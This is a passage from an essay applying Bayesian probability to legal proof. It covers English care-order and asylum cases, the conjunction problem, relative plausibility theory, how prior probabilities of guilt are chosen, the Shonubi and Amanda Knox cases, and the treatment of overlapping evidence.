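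Nicholls also wrote that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and that a court should therefore want stronger evidence for it. Many judges took this to mean that grave allegations require a higher standard of proof. In *Re B* the House of Lords rejected that reading and held that there is a single civil standard. Hale saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". In Bayesian terms, an event's rarity lowers its prior probability but does not change the standard of proof.

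### Five unconfirmed aircraft

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, the other dissenter in *Re H*, asked his colleagues to imagine the officials who gave air-raid warnings in 1940. They have received five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers, and they cannot say that any particular sighting was probably of a bomber. But they only need to decide whether there is a risk of a raid. The relevant fact for that decision is that five reports have come in, whether or not the reports are true, so the officials could properly sound the alarm.

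He thought the trial judge had been in a similar position. The judge had established smaller facts, which Browne-Wilkinson called micro-facts. The eldest girl had told a detailed and consistent story from the start. Mr R had had the chance to abuse her and had lied in denying that he was ever alone with any of the children. One of her sisters had described behaviour between Mr R and the girl that seemed inappropriate, and the mother had tried to stop that sister from talking to social workers. Other micro-facts counted against the girl's account. The judge based the "real possibility" on all of them, so Browne-Wilkinson did not accept that it was mere suspicion.

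His aircraft example is stronger than he realised. He conceded that the officials could not "logically have put together five non-proven sightings" and become satisfied that enemy aircraft were approaching, but they could have. Suppose the probability of a raid is 5% before any reports arrive, and each sighting is three times as probable if a raid is coming as if it is not. If the sightings are independent, each one multiplies the odds of a raid by 3.

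| Sightings | Odds of a raid | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

One sighting leaves a raid improbable, three meet the civil standard of proof, and five far exceed it. Combining the sightings this way would be wrong if all five watchers had mistaken the same flock of geese for raiders, because their reports would not be independent.

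Browne-Wilkinson may have had in mind five different aircraft, each probably friendly, so that no report supported any other. Even then, he was too cautious, because if each aircraft had an independent 14% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one was hostile would be a little over half.

Judge Davidson may still have got the facts right, since he seems to have weighed the micro-facts together before deciding that they fell short. But several items of evidence can together prove something that none of them proves alone, and Lord Lloyd saw this as a problem for the majority's rule. He imagined a court with three or four distinct worries about a child, each supported by credible evidence but none proved. If a judge thought each of three unconnected allegations 40% likely, the chance that at least one was true would be 78%, but a judge who took them one at a time would give each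 a probability of 0.

Nicholls did accept that facts which are trivial separately may together show that a child is at risk, but each fact must first be proved.

Lord Hoffmann conceded the logical point when the question came back in *Re B*. In the opening paragraphs of his speech, reposted by the blog Stop Injustice Now (2008), he distinguished a fact in issue, which a party must prove, from the material from which a court infers it, which need not all be proved. He wrote that there was "no conceptual reason" why a court predicting harm could not treat past events as material of this kind, and that doing so might be prudent for air-raid warnings. But the House had decided that this was inappropriate for care orders, and in 2008 it unanimously refused to change that decision.

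Hoffmann's explanation seems right, because it presents the rule as a choice about when the state may break up a family. Later judges have sometimes defended the rule as a truth about prediction. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) concerned a mother whose first baby had died at three weeks old with several fractured ribs. A judge had found that either she or her partner at the time was responsible, without deciding which. She later moved in with another man and three children. Stockton-on-Tees council's case relied only on the possibility that she had injured the baby, and the court dismissed it. Lady Hale wrote that "prediction is only possible where the past facts are proved."

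Taken literally, that is wrong. Insurers set premiums for drivers whose past carelessness they can only guess at, and the officials in 1940 could predict a raid from unconfirmed reports. Her other reason is better. Reasonable suspicion is enough for the authorities to investigate a family and take temporary measures, but in her view it cannot justify a care order, which often separates a child from the family permanently.

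The justices then disagreed about whether the possibility that the mother had injured the baby could count alongside other facts. Hale and several colleagues thought it could. Lords Wilson and Sumption thought it illogical that something which could not support a prediction alone should help to support one when combined with other facts, according to swarb.co.uk's summary, *In re J (Children)*. Their view follows if the court has already set the possibility to 0, because adding 0 changes nothing, but it does not follow for evidence in general. In the table of sightings, the third report takes the probability past 50% only because the first two have already raised it to 32%.

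An earlier case shows how firmly the judges wanted to keep degrees of belief out of these decisions. In *S-B (Children)* (2009), the trial judge found that one of two separated parents had injured their baby boy, and she put the chances at 60% for the father and 40% for the mother. The UK Supreme Court called such percentages "positively unhelpful" and ordered a new hearing. It also held that she could not predict harm to the boy's younger brother merely from a real possibility that the mother had hurt the older child. Yet estimating how safe the younger boy would be with his mother requires the probability that she had injured his brother, which the judge had put at 40%.

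The rule may cause fewer problems in practice than these cases suggest. Hale stressed in 2013 that a council rarely has only one unproved allegation to rely on. It can usually prove other facts without much difficulty, such as delay in finding a doctor, lies to social workers or violence between the adults.

### Asylum claims and doubtful evidence

Officials who decide asylum claims also have to predict harm from past events they can't check, and the courts have told them to do it differently. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside their own country because of a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". In 1988 the House of Lords held that a fear is well founded if there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution, which may be much less than 50%. Tribunals now accept a chance of one in ten.

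That decision left open how to treat doubtful claims about the past. The Immigration Appeal Tribunal answered in a case called *Kaja*, reported in 1995. Its majority refused to have a separate first stage for proving past events, because any uncertain evidence would drop out before anyone assessed the risk. The Court of Appeal's *Karanakaran v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2000) approved this approach. Lord Justice Brooke summarised *Kaja* as recognising four classes of evidence:

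- evidence that the decision-maker is certain about
- evidence that is probably true
- evidence that deserves some credence, though the decision-maker could not call it probably true
- evidence that deserves no credence at all

An asylum decision-maker disregards only evidence that deserves no credence, whereas a civil judge making a finding about the past would have to disregard anything merely possible.

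Karanakaran came from Jaffna in Sri Lanka, where the army, the Tamil Tigers or both had regularly raided his family's home. The tribunal thought he could reasonably live in Colombo instead. It had called some of the experts' concerns "pure speculation" and had considered each difficulty he would face in isolation. The Court of Appeal sent the case back. Brooke held that a decision-maker may discard an alleged event only if there is no real doubt that it did not happen. Lord Justice Sedley said more generally that no "probabilistic cut-off operates here" and that everything that could bear on the claim must get the weight it deserves, however small.

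In a made-up case, an official thinks it 40% likely that soldiers arrested an applicant last year because of his politics. If they did, he has a 30% chance of persecution on return, and if they did not, the chance is 2%. The overall risk is 0.4 × 30% plus 0.6 × 2%, or about 13%, which is enough for asylum. An official who treated any fact less than 50% likely as false would put the risk at 2% and refuse the claim.

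The approach does not always favour applicants. In a 2007 case about an Iranian Christian convert, Sedley warned that treating mere possibilities as probabilities would be unjust to the government, and treating near-certainties as possibilities would be unjust to the applicant. Bayesians would agree with both points.

Sedley's reason for counting doubtful evidence for an asylum seeker but not for a child who may be at risk was that an asylum claim is not a contest between two parties with rival accounts, and the decision-maker's job is to evaluate a risk. But a judge predicting harm to a child is also evaluating a risk. A more convincing difference is that a mistaken care order does grave harm to parents and children who have done nothing wrong, whereas a mistaken grant of asylum does no comparable harm to any particular person. That could justify requiring a higher risk before making a care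 order, but it is harder to see how it justifies leaving evidence out of the estimate of the risk.

Section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 moved asylum law part of the way back towards the civil courts' method for claims made on or after 28 June 2022. Applicants must now prove on the balance of probabilities that they have, or their persecutors think they have, a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and that they fear persecution because of it. If they prove both, the decision-maker applies the old, lower standard to decide whether persecution is reasonably likely, whether the home state would give protection, and whether the applicant could live safely elsewhere in that country.

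Some tribunal judges took the new section to mean that applicants must prove their whole story on the balance of probabilities. The Upper Tribunal corrected them in *DS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (25 August 2026). DS, an Afghan, said that the Taliban had attacked his relatives for refusing to let them use the family home against a nearby American base, and had later tried to recruit him. A judge assessed his account on the balance of probabilities, found it implausible and dismissed his appeal. The Upper Tribunal held that this standard applies only to the two questions about characteristic and fear. The decision-maker doesn't have to find each alleged event more likely than not, and must weigh all the evidence together for every question. The tribunal also held that a judge assessing the risk of persecution should leave out only evidence that deserves no credence at all.

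In her own guidance, the Home Secretary had already told officials not to ignore doubtful facts. Her lawyers conceded that the judge had made errors, and DS will get a fresh hearing. No one appears to have appealed against the ruling. The tribunal has listed it as unreported, which normally limits its use as a precedent, although the tribunal's president sat on the panel and the decision sets out general guidance.

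The tribunal quoted Sedley on a point that applies well beyond asylum. He called the civil courts' habit of treating whatever probably happened as having definitely happened "part of a pragmatic legal fiction". Even in an ordinary civil case, he wrote, the judge considers everything that bears on an alleged event, including items that are no more than "straws in the wind", and applies the balance of probabilities only at the end, not to each item. A civil judge can therefore combine weak evidence much as a Bayesian would, but must then round the probability of each fact in issue to 0 or 1.

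Section 32 still involves that kind of rounding. Suppose a tribunal thinks there is a 45% chance that the Taliban regard a man as an opponent, and a 40% chance that they would persecute him if they do. His overall risk is 18%, well above one in ten, yet his asylum claim fails because he hasn't proved that they more likely than not regard him as an opponent. He can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the tribunal must apply the lower standard to every part of his case. The *DS* ruling confirms that a judge may not reject the human rights claim just because the asylum claim failed, so the same evidence can be enough for his human rights claim even though it was too weak for asylum.

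### Two proved facts and an improbable claim

Rounding up causes the opposite error. Suppose a patient sues a surgeon. To win, she must prove that the surgeon was careless and that the operation, not her earlier illness, caused her injury. The judge thinks each claim is 70% likely, and the two are independent. She has proved both, so she wins. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

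| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The surgeon was careless and the operation caused the injury | 49% |
| The surgeon was careless but the illness caused the injury | 21% |
| The surgeon was careful and the operation caused the injury | 21% |
| The surgeon was careful and the illness caused the injury | 9% |

The patient's claim is slightly more likely to be false than true, and the probability falls further as the number of elements grows. A claim with five independent elements, each 70% likely, has a probability of 17%. Scholars call this the conjunction problem, and L. Jonathan Cohen made it one of his main objections to legal probabilism. He thought that courts were right to find for such a patient, so any theory that implied the verdict was mistaken had to be wrong.

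The problem is often milder than in the textbook case, because the elements of a legal claim tend to be correlated. Two facts that are each 70% likely have a joint probability between 40% and 70%, depending on how they are connected. If a careless operation is more likely to cause an injury than a careful one, proof of carelessness also supports causation. If the surgeon was 70% likely to have been careless, and there is an 85% chance that the operation caused the injury if he was, the probability of both is about 60%, and the patient should win under either method. But some claims do have independent elements, and probabilists have offered several replies to the problem.

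The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1987 that independent testimony can support a combination of facts more strongly than it supports any one of them, if we measure support properly. Suppose each of the two elements in the surgeon's case started with a probability of 50%. Evidence that raises one element to 70% has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. When both elements rise to 70%, the probability that both are true rises from 25% to 49%, which corresponds to a higher likelihood ratio of 2.9.

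Dawid is right about the evidence, but the balance of probabilities depends on how probable a claim is after the evidence, not on how much the evidence raised its probability, and this claim is still below 50%. A court that looked only at the likelihood ratio would also have to find against Wulky Wilkinsen on the commissioner's remark, even though the remark left him probably innocent.

Edward Cheng, an American law professor, proposed in 2013 that a civil court should compare the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately. The patient's account has a probability of 49%, and no other row of the table has more than 21%, so she wins, which is the verdict most people expect. But the method has an uncomfortable consequence in the version with five elements, where her account has a probability of 17% and each of its nearest rivals has 7%. She would still win, although there is an 83%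 chance that at least one thing she had to prove is false.

Probabilists can also accept the arithmetic and apply the standard to the claim as a whole. Legal probabilism, which Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defended in 2019, does not require a court to test the elements one by one. Under this approach the patient would narrowly lose, and her prospects would no longer depend on how a legislature had divided up the claim. If a statute had a single element, "careless treatment that caused the injury", the judge would put it at 49% and she would lose under the existing method too. It is odd that splitting the same requirement in two should let her win.

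Applying the standard to the whole claim would make it harder for plaintiffs to win. If a claim had five independent elements, the plaintiff would have to establish each one to a probability of about 87%. This approach would also change the usual practice in American civil trials, where judges generally tell jurors that the plaintiff must prove every element by a preponderance of the evidence and don't mention the probability of all the elements together.

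Lazic starts from that practice and argues that if each element has to meet the standard separately, there is no reason to compute the joint probability. In his view, legal standards are a policy choice, and probability theory can no more explain them than it can explain why 21 is the important score in blackjack. This removes the apparent contradiction, because two facts can each be probable while their combination is improbable, and a court can choose to consider only the individual facts.

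Probability theory can still describe the consequences of the choice, though. When courts weigh the elements one at a time, about 51 surgeons in a hundred cases like the patient's would have to pay without owing anything. With five elements at 70% each, about 83 defendants in a hundred would. That is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Supreme Court's stated purpose for the civil standard, which was to have the two sides share the risk of error about equally.

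Lazic also replies that the paradox disappears when we compare odds. Each element has odds of 0.7 to 0.3, and multiplying the two gives 5.4 to 1 in the patient's favour. But that figure is the 49% chance that she is right about both elements divided by the 9% chance that she is wrong about both. It leaves out the 42% chance that she is right about exactly one, in which case she should lose.

### Comparing whole stories

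Lazic takes the idea of comparing odds from relative plausibility theory, a rival to legal probabilism. Michael Pardo developed the theory with Ronald Allen, the critic whose small-town murder example appeared in the first section. In their theory, jurors compare the two sides' explanations by how coherent each one is, how much of the evidence it covers, how well it fits what they already know and how many unlikely assumptions it needs. A side wins if its explanation is better by enough to meet the standard of proof. The conjunction problem doesn't seem to arise, because jurors judge the patient's story as a whole, and it already includes both the careless surgeon and the harmful operation.

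Allen and Pardo present relative plausibility as an alternative to probability, but Lazic argues that the two are compatible. He borrows a distinction from the vision researcher David Marr between the task a system performs and the method it uses. A machine that receives the numbers 5, 6, 1, 8 and 3 and returns them in order is sorting, even if it doesn't use a particular sorting procedure. In Lazic's view, relative plausibility describes the task of a trial, and probability theory supplies a method. If comparisons of plausibility obey a few rules of consistency, a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox implies that they behave like probabilities. The ratio of two explanations' plausibilities is then the posterior odds.

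Probability theory does not require jurors to weigh evidence one item at a time. A juror can ask how probable an eyewitness's testimony, eyesight and honesty are together if the defendant is guilty, and how probable they are if he is innocent. This answers some of the standard complaints about probabilism, including critics' claim that Bayesians take items singly while jurors reason about the evidence as a whole.

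Lazic deals less convincingly with the other features that Allen and Pardo care about. Suppose the prosecution says that the accused committed a murder alone, and the defence says that six unconnected strangers did it together. If the evidence fits both stories equally well, Lazic would divide the plausibility of the defence story by a penalty for its complexity. He suggests that the penalty might be at least 15, the number of pairs among six people. That number is arbitrary. He also builds the penalty into the likelihood ratio, but a story that was improbable before anyone heard the evidence should have a low prior instead.

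For a murder trial without a body, Lazic would shrink the likelihood ratio by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, for example, a ratio of 100 becomes 10. He admits that choosing the power may be difficult. It would be simpler to count the possibility that the victim is alive among the ways in which the accused could be innocent. Lazic says these are only suggestions, and his main argument doesn't depend on them.

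A larger difficulty is that comparing two stories is different from asking whether a claim is true. Lazic specifies that the defence's explanation is the single story the defence actually tells, which need not cover all the ways in which the plaintiff could be wrong. The surgeon's prospects would then depend on what he chose to argue:

| The surgeon's case | Its probability | Odds in the patient's favour |
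|---|---|---|
| "I was careful, and the illness caused the injury" | 9% | 5.4 to 1 |
| "I was careful" | 30% | 1.6 to 1 |
| "At least one part of her claim is false" | 51% | 0.96 to 1 |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, but the surgeon wins only in the last. A well-advised surgeon would choose that one unless the court insisted on a more specific story.

The trial judge in the *Popi M* case also compared only two stories, and so came to blame a submarine. Allen and Pardo can reply that jurors may consider explanations that the parties don't offer. But if the jurors consider every way in which the patient's claim could be false, they are comparing 49% with 51%, and the conjunction problem returns.

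## Where the starting probability comes from

Anyone who uses Bayes' rule needs a prior, and the rule does not supply one. The choice often matters little when the evidence is strong, because most sensible priors lead to the same conclusion, but when the evidence is weak the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

The table below shows how a single item of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of either 5 or 10,000, changes four prior probabilities. The last column gives the number of independent items with a ratio of 5 needed to raise each probability above 95%.

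| Prior | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 10,000 | Items with a ratio of 5 needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 91% | 7 |
| 1% | 5% | 99% | 5 |
| 10% | 36% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 50% | 83% | 99.99% | 2 |

Suppose two jurors hear the same witness and agree that the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 5. One started with a 1% probability that the defendant is guilty and is now at about 5%, while the other started at 50% and is now at about 83%. Both updated correctly, so their disagreement comes entirely from their starting probabilities.

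### Misreading a match

The bloodstain in the earlier example matches the defendant and would match 5% of other people by chance. A prosecutor might tell the jury that there is only a 5% chance the blood came from someone else, so there is a 95% chance it is his. Thompson and Schumann (1987) called this the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. They had met an experienced prosecutor who insisted on calculating the probability of guilt this way.

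The 5% is the chance that a man who did not leave the blood would match, but the prosecutor has used it as the chance that a man who matches did not leave the blood. If 100 people could have left the blood, the defendant is about 17% likely to have left it, because about five of the others would match too. Thompson and Schumann compare the mistake to concluding that a man is a lawyer because he has a briefcase. Even if every lawyer owns a briefcase and only one person in ten does, most briefcase owners are not lawyers.

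The fallacy amounts to assuming a prior without stating it. An answer of 95% is almost exactly right for someone who thought, before the blood test, that the defendant had a 50% chance of being the source.

The lawyer who pointed to 500 matching people in the town and called the match worthless made the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy. His figure of 1 in 500 is correct if the jury knows nothing else about the defendant. But almost none of the other 499 are suspects, and any other evidence against the defendant does not apply to them.

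Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a written account of a robbery by a man in a ski mask. The police had caught a suspect nearby who fitted the shop clerk's description, and the students put the probability of his guilt at 25% on average. The students then learned that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair inside the mask. Half of them read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if he were innocent. The rest read that 2% of people have hair like this, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

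The two statements carry the same information, but the first group's final estimates averaged 72% and the second group's averaged 53%. In the first group, 22% of students answered exactly 98%, the figure the prosecutor's fallacy produces, compared with 4% in the second. One student in eight gave the hair no weight. If the students had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting figures, their answers would have averaged 93%.

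In a second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who put the probability of a suspect's guilt at 10% and then learned that the suspect shared the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. The correct updated probability is 92%. The students also read a short argument for each fallacy. Only 22% saw that both arguments were wrong, over two-thirds accepted the defence's, and their average answer was 28%. The students worked alone from summaries, with no opposing lawyers or fellow jurors to correct them, so the percentages may not apply to real juries.

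### Choosing a number

The simplest rule gives every hypothesis the same starting probability. With two hypotheses, guilty and not guilty, each starts at 50%. In a passage quoted in *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale, 2022), Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, recommended starting at 50% because he thought jurors who started anywhere else would be biased.

Equal shares depend on how one lists the possibilities, though. Listing only guilt and innocence gives each 50%, but if ten people were in the building, equal shares among them would give each person 10%. Even odds are also hard on defendants. The bloodstain that 5% of people would match has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises a 50% prior to just over 95%, so a juror who convicts at 95% would convict on a common blood type alone.

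Dale adds that a 50% start barely restrains jurors, because it doesn't limit how strongly they react to testimony. A juror who convicts whenever two witnesses have testified, whatever they said, still counts as a Bayesian who started at 50%. The same is true of other starting points, so this is not much of an objection to even odds in particular, but it does mean that a fair prior cannot make up for a juror's misjudgment of the evidence.

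Conviction rates make a poor starting probability. Van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues report in *Evaluating Methods for Setting a Prior Probability of Guilt* that about 90% of Dutch criminal cases ended in conviction in 2021. From that starting point, a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 2 is enough to raise the probability of guilt to 95%. But courts convicted those defendants because of the evidence against them, so a juror who starts at 90% and then hears the evidence counts it twice.

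The British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1977 that the starting probability should be one divided by the number of people who could have committed the crime. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, give the example of an island with 10,000 people. The defendant's DNA matches a trace from the crime scene, and one in 1,000 unconnected people would match by chance. The probability that he left the trace rises from 0.01% to only about 9%, because roughly ten other islanders would match too.

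On an island, it is easy to count the people who could have committed the crime. Elsewhere, someone has to draw a boundary, and Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024), in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, ask whether it should enclose the street, the neighbourhood or the country. Two judges who drew it differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Dahlman's Cambridge talk *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence* mentions another objection, that defendants in different trials would start with different priors, although a fair trial requires courts to treat them equally. Counting everyone in the world would remove the need for a boundary, but most of those eight billion people could not have been at the scene.

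In 2019 Norman Fenton, David Lagnado, Christian Dahlman and Martin Neil proposed an "opportunity prior", which uses the facts of the case to define the pool of possible suspects. According to the blog post *Defining the dreaded 'prior probability of guilt'* (2019), investigators find the closest place and time to the crime at which the defendant was definitely present, then estimate how many other people were at least as close. If a camera recorded the defendant five minutes' walk away five minutes before a murder, and 399 other people were as close, his prior is 1 in 400. The method works only if a crime certainly happened and one person committed it against one victim.

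Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this prior in a simulated town of 200 people, where they knew who the thief was. In each of 1,000 runs, someone stole a wallet. The evidence was whether a suspect was holding the wallet afterwards, whether a camera had recorded him at the scene, and whether anyone had caught him in the act. The researchers counted a probability above 95% as a conviction.

With the opportunity prior, the thief was convicted in 489 runs and the innocent person nearest the crime in two. With a fixed prior of 1%, there were only 13 convictions, all of thieves. Holding the wallet and appearing on camera had a combined likelihood ratio of about 240, which raises 1% only to 71%, so only thieves caught in the act were convicted. The opportunity prior led to convictions only when fewer than 25 people had been close enough to commit the theft. An investigator who undercounts the people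 nearby will therefore convict more innocent people.

Dahlman and Kolflaath prefer to use the same fixed prior in every trial. This treats defendants alike, and judges don't have to draw a boundary, but the prior isn't anybody's belief about the case. The Dutch scholars Ronald Meester and Lonneke Stevens imagine a partial DNA match, with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, against a man with no alibi. The match raises a prior of 1% to 95%, although about 8,500 people in the Netherlands would fit the profile and the same reasoning would convict any of them who lacked an alibi. Their paper *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court* concludes that attempts to put a number on the prior generally fail, even though a court cannot do without a prior.

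Dahlman and Kolflaath reply that setting the starting probability by counting people has the same defect. A match with a likelihood ratio of 350 million raises the probability for a Dutch suspect from 1 in 17 million, based on the population of the Netherlands, to 95%. But about 23 people in the world would match, two of them in Europe, and a court that counted all Europeans would give the second European a probability of 32%. The two probabilities add up to 127%. Dahlman and Kolflaath answer that each trial has its own set of probabilities, and that probabilities from different trials should not be added.

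That can work as a rule for courts, but it cannot describe what anyone believes about the crime, since only one person left the trace. The Dutch count went wrong because it gave foreigners zero probability. A detective would give most of the probability to people who lived nearby and a little to visitors, with the total adding up to 100%.

Another approach is to check whether the conclusion holds across a range of priors. In *State v. Boyd*, a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, the evidence was that one unrelated man in 1,121 would match the child's genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of paternity exceeds 90% for any prior above about 0.8%, and the mother's testimony and the other evidence justified a higher prior. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) argues that strong enough evidence "washes out" even a prior of one in a million.

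Evidence has to be very strong to overcome a very low prior. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises a prior of one in a million to only about 1%. With weak evidence, the result depends heavily on the prior. A likelihood ratio of 5 turns priors between 1% and 50% into posteriors between about 5% and 83%. Bozza and colleagues would treat that spread as useful information, because a conclusion that depends so heavily on the prior comes from a weak case.

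Forensic scientists avoid the problem by reporting only likelihood ratios. Mackor (2025) explains in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* that the experts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute do this because they see only part of each case, and estimating the prior is the court's job. This division of labour is sensible, but the court still needs a prior to turn a ratio into a probability.

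Dutch courts have repeatedly declined to rely on experts who calculated the probability of guilt for a whole case. One court objected in 2018 that the prior could only be a subjective estimate. That is true, but judges who never state a prior also rely on subjective estimates, which nobody else can check. Mackor suggests that judges could reach a provisional view in their usual way and then compare it with a rough calculation, known in the Netherlands as "Bayes on a beer mat".

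### Is the presumption of innocence a prior?

In *State v. Skipper* (1994), the Connecticut Supreme Court decided that Bayes' rule was incompatible with the presumption of innocence. It reasoned that a juror who must presume innocence starts with a prior probability of guilt of zero, which no evidence can raise. The arithmetic is right, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. But the presumption can't mean that guilt is impossible, because then there would be no reason to hold a trial.

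Fenton and colleagues suggest a low prior that gives the defendant the same chance of being guilty as anyone else who could have committed the crime. Like them, Dahlman and Kolflaath think the presumption of innocence governs the prior, while Meester and Stevens think the two are unrelated.

An example from Dahlman and Kolflaath counts against their own view. Someone commits a crime in a locked room, and it must have been X or Y. The law presumes the innocence of whichever of them prosecutors charge, but nobody could consistently believe that both are probably innocent. Dahlman and Kolflaath conclude that each presumption exists only within its own trial. A simpler conclusion is that the presumption isn't an estimate of probability. A juror may think X is 50% likely to be guilty and must still acquit him if the prosecution proves nothing more.

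The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979). It described the presumption of innocence as a doctrine that allocates the burden of proof, and added that the presumption may also warn jurors not to draw suspicion from an arrest or a charge. That warning lowers the prior, though not to any particular number. Police rarely arrest people at random, so a Bayesian outside the courtroom would count an arrest as evidence of guilt. A juror has to ignore it, which is reasonable because the police usually acted on much the same evidence that the juror is about to hear.

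### Which group to count

Every person belongs to many groups, and the prior depends on which group it is taken from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Its best-known legal example is the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian who collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge. In December 1991 customs officers at Kennedy airport found that he had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on how much he had smuggled in total, and he had made seven earlier trips. Judge Jack Weinstein estimated the total by multiplying 427.4 grams by eight, but an appeal court rejected the estimate as too speculative.

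The government's expert then collected records of 117 Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport over about the same period. He calculated a 99% chance that Shonubi had brought in more than two kilograms on the seven earlier trips. Weinstein imposed the same sentence. In 1997 the appeal court overturned it, ruling that figures about other smugglers were not specific evidence about Shonubi.

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked in 2001 why Nigerian couriers were the right group to compare Shonubi with. He was also a toll collector, and toll collectors typically smuggle no heroin.

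James Franklin, an Australian mathematician, replied that the right group is the one defined by every feature relevant to the outcome. We already know that Shonubi smuggled heroin by swallowing it, and his day job is irrelevant to how much he could swallow. The method and the route are probably relevant, and whether nationality is relevant depends on the data. Edward Cheng, the law professor who wanted courts to compare the parties' stories, offered a more practical answer in 2009. Statisticians routinely choose between models by rewarding a close fit to the data and penalising needless detail, and a judge could choose between groups in the same way. The judge would only need to consider the groups that the two sides proposed.

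These replies deal well with the toll collectors. They work best when there are records of many similar cases, and even then the records can mislead, since the couriers who were caught may have carried more than those who got through. When the question is whether one person committed an unusual crime, there may be no records of similar cases.

Basing the starting probability on a group's crime rate can be unfair even when the statistics are sound. Suppose men from one neighbourhood commit a certain crime at twice the rate of other men, and a court starts with a 2% probability of guilt for them and 1% for everyone else. To raise that probability above 95%, the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 930 for a man from the neighbourhood and about 1,900 for an outsider. An innocent man from the neighbourhood can therefore go to prison on misleading evidence with half the likelihood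 ratio needed to convict an outsider.

The philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil argued in 2020 that this violates innocent defendants' right not to face a higher risk of wrongful conviction than other innocent people facing similar charges. They think that evidence such as fingerprints or eyewitnesses does not violate this right, because no one can tell in advance which innocent people it will wrongly implicate. Their objection concerns what a court may do to people, not whether the 2% is accurate.

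### The argument over Amanda Knox

A prior also depends on how the suspect was identified. In 2009, Yudkowsky described the mistake of "privileging the hypothesis" with the example of a murder in a city of a million people. The police have no clues, but a detective suggests considering one particular resident because he could have done it. The probability that he did is one in a million, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would raise it only to 50%. Most of the evidence needed to solve the murder is needed just to justify considering him. If the detective considers him without that evidence, a few weak facts about him will look much more important than they are.

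Members of the LessWrong forum applied this idea to a real case later that year. Meredith Kercher, a British student, was murdered in her flat in Perugia, Italy, on 1 November 2007. Within days the police arrested her American flatmate Amanda Knox, Knox's boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito, and a bar owner whom Knox had wrongly accused under questioning. Investigators then matched a handprint in the victim's blood, and DNA from her body, to a local man, Rudy Guede. They released the bar owner but kept the other two in custody. One court convicted Guede in 2008, and another convicted Knox and Sollecito in December 2009.

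A few days after the second verdict, a LessWrong user called komponisto asked readers how probable it was that each of the three was guilty. The answers for Knox varied widely, and many were well below 50%. Komponisto then argued that she was very unlikely to be guilty, because students with no history of violence almost never murder their flatmates and Guede's guilt already explained the killing. The police had suspected Knox before they knew about Guede, and komponisto thought nothing they had found since was strong enough to justify still suspecting her.

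The result can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there were three independent suspicious facts about Knox, such as her changing account of the evening, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. Together they would raise a prior of 0.1% to 11%, and a prior of 10% to 93%. Choosing between such priors raises the reference class problem again, because a flatmate with a key is a likelier suspect than a randomly chosen student. The actual facts may not have been independent, since several came from the same few days of police questioning.

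One commenter thought it laughable that people who had spent a few minutes online should overrule jurors who had studied the case for months. The verdict was evidence for anyone who knew nothing else about the case. Readers who had examined the evidence behind it had less reason to change their estimates because of the verdict, since doing so would count much of that evidence twice.

An appeal court acquitted Knox and Sollecito in 2011, after independent experts had criticised the DNA evidence against them. Italy's highest court annulled the acquittals in 2013, and a court in Florence convicted the pair again in 2014. In March 2015 the highest court overturned those convictions and definitively acquitted both.

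The outcome favours the forum's sceptics, but only slightly. If Knox was innocent, a reader who had put her guilt at 1% gave the truth a probability of 99%, and a reader who had said 40% gave it 60%. The likelihood ratio between them is 1.65, which is weak evidence that the first reader was the better judge. The acquittal also doesn't prove that Knox was innocent, and komponisto didn't pick the case at random, since he already thought the verdict was wrong. Only a long series of such estimates could show whether an hour of reading online gives more accurate results than a year in court, and most verdicts are never independently checked.

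## When adding up weak evidence misleads

The ten facts about the warehouse employee raised suspicion from 1% to 37%, but only because they were independent, nobody had picked them to strengthen the case, and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A mistake about any of these conditions can make even a careful calculation misleading, and the resulting error grows with the number of facts.

### Items that overlap

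Suppose a camera outside a shop films someone who looks like the defendant. The chance of such a recording is 90% if he was there and 10% if he was not, since a lookalike might have walked past. The likelihood ratio is 9, which raises a prior probability of 10% that he was there to 50%. A second camera, pointing at the same doorway, films the same figure. Multiplying the odds by 9 again would give 90%.

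But if a lookalike walked past the first camera, the second was bound to film him too. Once we know what the first camera recorded, the second recording is about equally probable whether or not the defendant was there, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability should stay near 50%. The second recording helps only by making faults in the first camera, such as a wrong clock, less likely.

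The correct rule for two items is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first item × ratio of the second item, given the first

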